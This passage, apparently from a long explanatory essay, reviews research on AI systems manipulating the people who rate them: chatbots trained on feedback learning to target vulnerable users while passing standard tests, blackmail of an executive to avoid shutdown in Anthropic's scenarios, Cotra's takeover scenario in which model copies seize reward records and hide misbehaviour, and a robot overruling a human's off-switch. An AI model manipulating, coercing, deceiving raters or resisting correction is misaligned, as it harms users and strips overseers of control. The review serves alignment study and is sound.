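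Language models played the users. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. At the start it behaved almost faultlessly, apart from some of its advice on actions. The researchers retrained it on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback, using KTO, an algorithm that doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and early trials with a different training method gave similar results.

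At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is hard to believe of people seeking therapy. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users independent-minded, so that they rewarded sound advice. Only a minority would reward the assistant for encouraging their harmful habits, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A description that did not call the user gullible worked as well, as long as it distinguished the two groups. Treating the groups differently gets more reward than treating everybody alike, so training leads to this behaviour without a plan to prey on anyone.

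Such targeting is hard to detect because tests that do not reproduce the cues of vulnerability never trigger it. The trained models often scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and there was no difference when 2% of users were vulnerable.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk, yet it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, which would reassure a developer for no good reason. The other was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but for different reasons in different environments it fell short:

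- In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations. The assistant learned from the borderline ones that remained and went on to behave in plainly harmful ways.
- In flight booking and advice on actions, the filter often failed to recognise the harm. It put an end to the lies about bookings, and the assistant learned instead to steer customers away from booking, which the filter let through.

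The researchers also let a trained therapy model write out private reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it was willing to deceive her for her own benefit. It rarely stated a harmful motive. Williams and colleagues call this written reasoning motivated reasoning. It is weak evidence of a deliberate strategy, because the training had never rewarded written reasoning and models' explanations can misrepresent how they reach an answer.

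No real person took part in these experiments. In the advice environment, users who did the harmful thing always had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training on longer conversations, of up to ten exchanges, was too unstable to show whether manipulation grows with time. The results apply more to users than to paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the particular contractor who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor a trick to that person.

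A follow-up suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the environments, excluding flight booking. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. Larger models exploited the vulnerable users less in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more in advice on actions (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

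Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice environment step by step to find out why. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The link reversed once the prompts also stated that the user was vulnerable and her writing style no longer revealed it. Larger models seem to take more care when told that someone is fragile, but they also seem better at noticing that a person wants approval and at giving it.

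The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues sampled 160 conversations in each round and trained on the best and worst ten, so one rare harmful answer with a high rating could shape the next version of the model. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that compares a handful of answers to the same prompt and can strengthen only what the model produces fairly often. With GRPO, large models with safety training seldom gave harmful therapy advice, while two mid-sized models without safety training learned to give it readily. Safety training therefore offers some protection, because it makes harmful answers too rare for the model to discover by trial and error. This study also used simulated users, and its models are much smaller and older than the leading models of 2026.

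### When a high rating is fairly earned

A traveller asks whether 50 minutes is long enough to change planes in Zurich. The assistant checks and correctly tells her that it is, and she presses thumbs-up in relief. The assistant has influenced its rater and raised its reward, just as it did with the false booking message. Training strengthens both answers in the same way. If influencing the rater were wrong in itself, every useful assistant would be doing something wrong.

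Intention does not distinguish the two cases, because trial and error can produce the lie without it. A ban on false statements would prohibit the false booking message, but not an accurate remark about the weather that puts a customer off New York, or a discussion of smoking that leaves out the risks. Research on persuasion therefore covers more than false statements. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) includes distortive and coercive persuasion as well as deception, and cites earlier work that separates rational persuasion from manipulation.

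To count sycophantic answers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues first judge whether the user's claim is sound and then whether the reply endorses it. They count agreement against the model only when the claim needed correction, and they also treat attacking a sound claim as a mistake. Their automatic grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items. The rule works where somebody can establish whether the claim is sound, which the user who asked often cannot do.

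Lang and colleagues' idea of overestimation suggests a more general test, which is whether the rater would still give the same rating if she knew everything relevant and had time to think. An influence is illegitimate to the extent that the rating depends on her ignorance or haste. The traveller's thumbs-up would pass this test, as would one for a courteous tone, but the thumbs-up for the false booking would fail. Wen and colleagues measured something close to this for the reading questions when they compared hurried raters with people who had no time limit. Whether a compliment passes depends on whether the customer would mark the answer down once she noticed how the compliment was affecting her judgement.

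The test is harder to apply to the man in therapy talk who wants permission to drink. He may know all the risks and still reward the assistant that says yes. His rating accurately reflects what he wants tonight, so the assistant won it illegitimately only if his calmer judgement takes precedence. Most people would say it does here. But an assistant that always put users' considered wishes ahead of their present ones would be insufferable, and Williams and colleagues' models excused their manipulation as being for the user's own good.

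The test also relies on the rater's considered judgement being her own, but months of conversation with the assistant may have changed that judgement too.

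## Changing, pressuring or replacing the rater

Russell's claim is about lasting control over the rater, whereas a compliment or a false booking message wins one rating and barely changes her. A system could gain lasting control in several ways, which alter different parts of the reward process. Some require the system to plan ahead, taking steps that earn no reward until a later one succeeds, and it would rarely find such plans by trial and error.

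| Way of gaining control | Link altered | What the system needs | Foresight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone to reset the reward | The number recorded | Knowledge of how the reward is set, and contact with someone who can change it | Nearly always |
| Changing what the rater wants | What the rater judges | Repeated contact, and credit for later ratings | No |
| Making the rater dependent | What the rater sees and judges | Enough usefulness that she stops checking | No |
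| Threatening or bargaining | The number recorded, which no longer matches her judgement | Something she fears or wants | For serious threats |
| Taking the rater's place | The number recorded, with the rater bypassed | Access to the records, and a way to keep people out | Yes, unless developers grant the access |

### Persuading someone to reset the reward

Suppose the flight-booking assistant writes to the engineer who maintains its scoring and argues that the formula treats it unfairly. If she agrees and changes the formula, its scores go up whatever the customers think. AlphaGo++ used its patterns of stones in the same way. The assistant would have to know that a formula exists and who controls it. It would also need foresight, because it gets no reward for the message until she changes the formula. In ordinary training no engineer ever responds to such a message by changing the formula,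 so no reward strengthens the attempt.

Several large trials have measured how well AI can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models argued for set positions in conversations averaging nine minutes. Across the conditions tested, they moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed.

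The models persuaded mainly by making many checkable claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. In the most persuasive combinations, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

One part of the project resembles training on a rater's reactions. The researchers trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind, then had the chatbots send the reply with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models they tested. A small, 8-billion-parameter model went from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. A developer can therefore make a chatbot moderately more persuasive by rewarding it for changing minds.

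AI also persuades better than skilled people do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders:

- by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public;
- by 5.6 points more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament;
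- by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours;
- by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

When the researchers limited the AI to writing as much and as fast as a human typist, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Its advantage seems to come from the number of claims it can produce. Listeners were poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that the other party had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

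Resetting a reward is an action, however, and opinions predict actions poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 people and found that AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes correlated with its effects on behaviour. In the contest with human persuaders, AI also drew larger donations to Save the Children than canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. The difference was 14.7% of a £1 bonus.

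People risk very little by signing a petition or giving away a few pence. An engineer who rewrites a scoring formula at an AI's request risks her job, and colleagues may review the change. The trials show that AI can persuade strangers to do small favours, but they don't show that it can persuade an engineer to change how it is scored.

### Changing what the rater wants

In *Human Compatible*, Russell says an intelligent machine might set out to change people's preferences "to make the preferences easier to satisfy". The woman who scores her garden robot every evening might prefer roses, which are hard to grow, to gravel, which needs only raking. If the robot can bring her to love gravel, it will earn top marks with little effort, and her scores will be sincere.

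Russell separates preference change from what he calls preference update. In an update, a person learns something about tastes she already had, perhaps by living with a gravel path and finding that it suits her. A preference change has some cause other than such evidence, in the extreme case drugs or brain surgery. He also accepts that no rule could ban machines from having any effect on preferences, because people's experiences shape their preferences and any useful machine alters those experiences.

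The robot can do this without a theory of her taste. Suppose a company trains thousands of such robots on their total scores for the season. Some owners happen to get gravel early, grow used to it and give higher scores in later months. Training then strengthens the habit of laying gravel early. This only works if training credits early actions with later scores, but the robot itself doesn't have to look ahead.

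*Optimisation in manipulating humans*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, considers an AI that must satisfy human preferences and can also alter them. Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of person such an AI might produce. An "engineered fanatic" wants only what the AI finds easiest to supply, and a yes-man agrees to anything it suggests.

Armstrong had hoped to detect manipulation from the kind of fanatic the AI prefers to produce, which depends on fine details of its scoring. If its designers doubled the points for satisfying a lover of roses, it might stop producing lovers of gravel. Some such adjustments would make no difference to an AI that could not influence anyone, so a change in people's final values in response to them would be a sign of manipulation.

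This test doesn't work for a yes-man, because an AI would want him as its rater under almost any scoring the designers chose. He is also the ideal rater for a signal maximiser, because he approves even when the robot fails to rake, which a gravel fanatic would mark down.

### A formal model of changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, adds preference change to the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In the standard theory, the true reward R(s, a, s′) is one fixed function. The paper instead uses R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change θ as well as the world, so an event that is good by her current standards may be bad by her later ones.

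Their main example is Bob, who uses a recommender system. In each round the system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer, and leaving him alone turns him back. The rewards are:

| Who judges | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he started | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob judges each round by the views he holds when it begins, much as a user does when clicking or rating. Leaving him alone for H rounds yields a total reward of 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time yields −100 in the first round and 100 in each later one, a total of 100(H − 1) − 100.

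| Rounds | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more rounds, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he initially wanted the system never to do this.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the AI can earn a higher average reward per round from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged person, then over a long enough run every optimal policy changes her. The logic is the same as in the break-even calculation for seizing control.

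The obvious fix is to stop scoring each round by the views Bob holds at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose, including this kind of scoring.

| Objective | How it scores an outcome | Bob's fate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's views at each moment | Converted | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | By her views at the end | Converted, even in one round | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
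| Initial reward | By her views at the start | Left alone | Can lock in whatever views she starts with |
| Natural shifts reward | By the views she would have had without the system | Left alone | Cannot help her improve on those views |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time, but the system may not alter how her views develop | Left alone | May do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | By the next reward only | Left alone | Still favours clickbait |
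| Privileged reward | By one set of views the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Somebody has to select |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that no version of her thinks worse than inaction | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |

They conclude that all eight either lead to undesirable influence in some cases or are too cautious to be much use. Initial reward, for instance, looks safe for Bob but fails Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into writing poetry and continues even though he hates it once he starts, because only his original view counts.

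Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to final reward, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. The comparison is loose for a single answer, which seldom changes anyone as thoroughly as Bob was changed, but it would be closer if developers asked for a single rating at the end of a month's work.

Another of their examples has the same reward numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudges at first, but once energised she is glad of them and wants more. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of this. A formula that uses only the rewards must treat the two cases the same, so somebody has to judge which influence is acceptable.

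The model shows what a maximiser would gain by changing people, assuming it knows their preferences and how its actions affect those preferences. The rewards are invented, so they don't indicate how easily a real Bob could be converted.

### Whether social-media feeds have done it already

Russell thinks that content feeds have already changed users' preferences on a large scale. He argues that a feed optimized for clicks does best by learning to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than by finding what the user likes. The 2021 blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* calls this claim bold and surprising and asks what evidence supports it.

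To confirm the claim, a study would have to show that feeds change what people want, that this change makes their clicks easier to predict, and that the algorithm learned to cause the change because doing so increased its reward. Most research has addressed only the effect on people.

Some of the harm that critics attribute to altered preferences may have another explanation. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note that many people regret the time they spend on these platforms. They argue that platforms mistakenly take what users do as a guide to what users want. In this account, the feed serves impulses that users already had. Someone who cannot resist a quarrel, for example, will click on quarrels and later wish she had not.

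*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* fits that explanation. It found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking selected for them. The study did not test whether users' preferences had changed, but if the feed had thoroughly reshaped their tastes, they should have liked the political tweets it showed them.

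Field experiments on social media feeds have had mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly.

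In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching X users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed, and the reverse, over seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions on several issues in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. If feeds have lasting effects of this kind, an experiment that only removes the algorithm will tend to miss them.

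The X experiment comes closest to what Russell describes, because the feed changed what people chose to see next. The experiment did not measure whether they became easier to predict or whether the algorithm gained clicks by changing them. His example is therefore a plausible account of an incentive, but there is no proof that this incentive has led any feed to change its users.

### Persuasion over weeks and months

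A rater who has been persuaded may later return to her earlier view. In the British trials of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later contest with human persuaders, the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

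A single conversation therefore gives a chatbot only weak influence over a person. But a chatbot that someone uses every day can return to the subject, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or build on it.

The best test so far found that repeating persuasion had little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

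| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in a hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw an argument about it. But even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier habits offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations, yet their views shifted no more. Passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

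Hidden persuasion also made users slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to go on using it. Velez and colleagues then generated openly persuasive replies to the same opening messages and scored both sets with a reward model. The hidden persuasion replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on ratings would thus discourage a chatbot from lecturing people about politics more than from influencing them subtly.

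These results are evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily win its users over without their noticing. They are less informative about whether it can change the standards a rater uses to judge it, because universal basic income rarely comes up, whereas every answer gives a user some idea of what a good answer looks like. The chatbot also followed a fixed instruction and got no extra reward for changing users' opinions.

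Some research comes closer to testing whether an AI can change a rater's standards. In a small experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot argued that people should judge certain behaviour less harshly. Participants' judgements became markedly more lenient and stayed so for up to two weeks, while those of a control group hardly changed. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for longer studies, with records of persuasive conversations that 770 Italian adults held with AI in four waves. Russell's argument concerns systems that can earn higher ratings by changing their raters, which no system in these trials could do.

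### Making the rater dependent

A system can gain influence over its rater without changing any of her opinions about the work. A few months of reliable bookings could turn the wary flight customer, who valued a bare confirmation at −0.2, into the trusting one, who valued it at 0.8. The assistant would then earn one point more for the same message, whether or not it was true.

Her trust would be reasonable at first, since the assistant has earned it. But checking takes time, so she opens the booking records less and less often, until she sees only what the assistant tells her. If she also stops arranging trips herself, she loses the practice she would need to recognise a poor itinerary. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training rewards the assistant for being useful and she wants to save effort.

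People come to trust and rely on chatbots. During the four weeks before the hidden persuasion began, participants' trust in the chatbot built by Velez and colleagues rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Those who trusted it more seemed easier to persuade afterwards, shifting by 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021 for the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. This may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Neither study measured whether dependence leads people to rate worse answers more highly, as the flight example assumes.

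### Threats and bargains

Threats best fit Russell's word "forces". They are less stable than altered preferences, because a threatened rater will report the truth as soon as she feels safe. To receive the maximum reward "at all times", the system would have to keep her under threat permanently and stop her from telling anyone.

An AI can learn the mildest bargains without planning. Suppose a chatbot happens to stop halfway through a recipe and offer the rest in return for a thumbs-up. If enough users comply, training will make the offer more common. Blackmail does require planning, because finding a secret and making a threat earn no reward until the victim gives in.

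Language models can devise such a plan. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model manages a company's email, and the messages show that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

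The models in these scenarios faced replacement, a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's plans, or both. Nobody was rating their work, so reward was not the motive. They are more like the assistant that pleases its customers to serve some other goal than like a signal maximiser. The experiment therefore supports Russell's premise that a system can influence the people around it, but does not show that pursuing ratings would lead it to coerce them.

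The set-up was also contrived. The researchers placed the secret where the model would read it and left few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where its output described the situation as real, compared with 6.5% of those where its output described it as a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the behaviour as play-acting, although a model's statements about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

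### Taking the rater's place

A system that can write its own scores doesn't need the rater's approval. She may still give its answers low scores, but they no longer reach the training program. The simplest way this can happen is for developers to set it up, as Africa and Ting did with models that graded their own work. A system without such permission would have to break into the records, then keep people from restoring them.

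Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, described how that might come about in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). In her scenario a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of computer tasks, with human feedback as the main source of reward. Events then unfold as follows:

1. Alex learns how its raters think, including their mistakes and biases. Where an honest answer would score worse than a pleasing one, training favours the pleasing one.
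2. While people can still check its work and retrain it, Alex behaves well, because good behaviour brings the highest ratings.
3. Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on research, which soon moves too fast for people to follow.
4. The copies can now take over the computers that record their rewards and enter any scores they like. To keep those scores, they must also prevent people from regaining control.

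Cotra explicitly assumes that Magma is racing its competitors, that its training method works well enough to produce an extremely capable model, and that it takes only the most straightforward safety measures, such as correcting bad behaviour when someone notices it. She thinks such corrections could teach Alex to avoid being caught. She also argues that Alex could have reason to seek control over the company's computers even if it didn't value reward for its own sake, because that control would help with many other goals.

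This scenario requires more foresight than any other form of control, since Alex must behave well for a long time before it can gain anything by misbehaving. It also differs from Russell's prediction, because Alex does not need to force anyone to give it high marks. Coercing the rater would be worthwhile only if she controlled something Alex could not reach, such as a physical button or a password she had never written down.

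## Russell's remedy: treating the reward signal as evidence

Russell would keep the ratings but have the machine treat them as evidence, possibly noisy, about the true reward. He argues that the environment "can only supply information about the reward", not the true reward itself. He infers that a robot built on this view can only lose by interfering with the source of its evidence, just as a driver who is short of petrol gains nothing by bending the needle of the fuel gauge.

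### What a forced rating is worth

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A robot must lay one garden, and its owner is equally likely to want gravel or roses. The robot shows her a sketch of a gravel garden, and she answers with a thumbs-up (1) or a thumbs-down (0). Her answer matches what she wants 90% of the time. The robot then lays one of the two gardens, and the true reward is 1 if she wants that garden and 0 if she doesn't.

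If she answers freely, the robot follows her answer and is right 90% of the time. If the robot forces a thumbs-up, the answer is the same whatever she wants, so the odds stay at 50:50 and the robot can only guess.

| | Expected rating | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Owner answers freely | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Robot forces a thumbs-up | 1 | 0.5 |

A robot that maximises the reward signal forces the rater to give a thumbs-up, because that raises its signal from 0.5 to 1. A robot that maximises the true reward leaves her alone, because forcing her would reduce its reward by 0.4. It would do the same even if she were right only 60% of the time, since her unforced answers would still bring it 0.6.

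### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, defines the formal version of this idea, the assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out someone's reward function from her behaviour. A robot that watches its owner every morning can infer that she likes coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. In an assistance game, the robot's fixed aim is for her to get what she wants.

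The game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these parts:

- a set of world states s;
- a set of actions for each player, aᴴ and aᴿ;
- a rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) that gives the probability of each next state;
- a parameter θ that describes what the human wants;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which is the payoff of both players;
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ) and a discount factor γ.

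| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Current state and past actions of both | Knows | Knows |
| Starting probabilities of each θ | Knows | Knows |
| The actual θ | Knows | Must infer |
| Payoff | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The same |

The robot chooses its actions based on the states and actions it has seen so far. It shares the payoff with the human but never receives it as a number during the game, so there is no reward signal to seize. If the human gives a rating, that is one of her actions. Russell says loosely that the human "knows" θ, meaning that she acts as if she knew it, much as people can tell "cat" from "cut" without being able to state the rule.

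Because the human and the robot share the payoff, the human gains by teaching. In one small example, she makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The values of a paperclip and a staple always add up to $1, but only she knows the split. If a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her, she would do best on her own by making two staples, worth $1.10. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth $49.50, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, she loses 10 cents on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is $51. In the game's solution, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, and the robot takes that choice as a sign that the value is in this range. An observer who assumed that she was making what she liked best would misjudge how much she values each item.

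Russell uses a similar game to explain why a robot might let people switch it off. A digital assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user. As far as it knows, the booking is worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. It has three options:

- **Book at once.** The average value is +10.
- **Drop the plan.** The value is 0.
- **Explain the plan and let her switch it off.** There is a 40% chance that she dislikes the hotel and switches the assistant off, for a value of 0. There is a 60% chance that she lets it go ahead, for an average of +30. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

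The assistant does best by leaving her the switch, because it learns from her decision. This holds whenever she decides correctly and the assistant is not certain what she would decide.

### Evidence that the robot can steer

The garden robot left its owner alone because it recognised that a forced thumbs-up would be worthless. In a modified version of the example, the robot counts every thumbs-up as sincere, however it came about. Roses are also harder to grow, so a rose garden is worth only 0.5 to an owner who wants one.

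If she answers freely, the robot lays gravel half the time, for an expected reward of 0.9, and roses half the time, for an expected reward of 0.45, which averages 0.675. If it forces her to approve the gravel, it expects to be 90% sure afterwards that she wants gravel, and so expects a reward of 0.9. But she wants gravel only half the time, so the true reward averages 0.5.

| | Free answers | Forced thumbs-up for gravel |
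|---|---|---|
| What this robot expects | 0.675 | 0.9 |
| True reward on average | 0.675 | 0.5 |

This robot does not care about ratings, but it still forces her to give them because they lead it to "learn" that she has the preference that is easier to satisfy. Calling the ratings "evidence" instead of "reward" is therefore not enough, and the robot must also correctly account for how its actions affect that evidence.

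In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied this problem for agents that learn what to maximise while maximising it. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can change, on average, what it learns. Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask its mother even if doing so loses it 1 point under either goal, because it still gets 9 points instead of 1.

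They also trained simple agents on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. For comparison, they trained a second kind of agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asks her.

| Parents' answers | Agent that can rig its learning | Agent with the fixed question |
|---|---|---|
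| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother first, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: expects 4.9, true reward −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |

In the second row, the first agent can predict that both parents would say "doctor". But as long as it doesn't ask, its goal officially remains half banker and half doctor, and the money scores well on the banker half. An assistant would be doing the same thing if it avoided asking a question because the answer would make its job harder.

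Preventing the agent from shifting the average is not enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose colour and goal depend on a coin toss. On heads it plays white and should make white win, and on tails it plays black and should make black win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals. Each goal remains 50% likely, so the process is not riggable, but the agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. They therefore ask for the learning process to be *uninfluenceable*, a stronger property that requires what the agent learns to depend only on facts about the world that its actions cannot change.

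Designers can give any learning process this property by making the question counterfactual. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever goal someone *will* write in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write the goal itself. If it is instead told to maximise the goal that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing from writing the goal. The difficulty is then estimating what would have happened, which the agent can never observe.

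### Value reinforcement learning

Another approach leaves the question alone and restricts what the agent may do. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that uses its reward signal to learn the true reward function. It has two sets of beliefs:

- B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will *receive* the reward signal r in state s, with any tampering taken into account.
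- C(u) is the probability that u is the true reward function. It implies a probability C(r | s) that r is the *true* reward in state s.

Everitt and Hutter prove that, without any restriction, this agent values every action exactly as a signal maximiser does, so it is no safer. Once it has received r in state s, it considers possible only the reward functions u for which u(s) = r, so the true reward it expects equals the signal.

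Their restriction allows an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to. This means the agent must expect the same signals it would expect if every signal were true. In the garden example, the robot's beliefs imply a 50% chance of a sincere thumbs-up for gravel. Forcing the owner would make a thumbs-up certain, so the restriction rules it out. It would also rule out a compliment that the robot expects to raise its rating above what the work deserves, without designers having to list each forbidden trick.

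The proof takes one line. Averaged over the signals the agent expects, its later belief in u is

Σᵣ B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u)

because B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The agent can still learn from the signal it actually receives, but it cannot plan to learn something convenient. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing the milk is informative, but the decision to look should not be.

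In their example, a chess agent is unsure whether it should win or lose. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the correct function, on which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a wrong one, on which a loss is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 on both. The unrestricted agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1. It would treat that report as proof of the wrong function, so it values the plan at 1. The restricted agent values a loss at (2/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 1) = −1/3 and prefers the neutral position.

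The result covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires B and C to agree whenever nobody has tampered with the signal, and it is still an open question how to guarantee this in a large system. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating the beliefs in a few situations that the designers know are free of tampering. In their toy model, with ten candidate reward functions, two well-chosen situations were enough. The ordinary agent in that model always chose a rigged sensor, whereas under most settings the restricted agent could choose only unrigged sensors.

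### When the robot's assumptions are wrong

These guarantees hold only if the machine has roughly the right picture of the human, including how often she makes mistakes. Suppose the hotel assistant believes that its user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether she likes the hotel or not. The value of leaving the decision to her falls to

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

where 8e is the cost of bad bookings that she lets through. Booking at once is worth 10, so the assistant stops deferring if it thinks she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. Russell accepts this as correct behaviour towards someone who really is that unreliable. His example is a self-driving car that should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the motorway. But if the assistant puts her error rate at 40% when it is really 5%, it overrules her and gives up 6.7 points of value that her judgement would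 have brought.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which the robot's own program contains an error. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. When θ = 1, the risky action is worth −50 to the human, but the faulty robot values it at 54.

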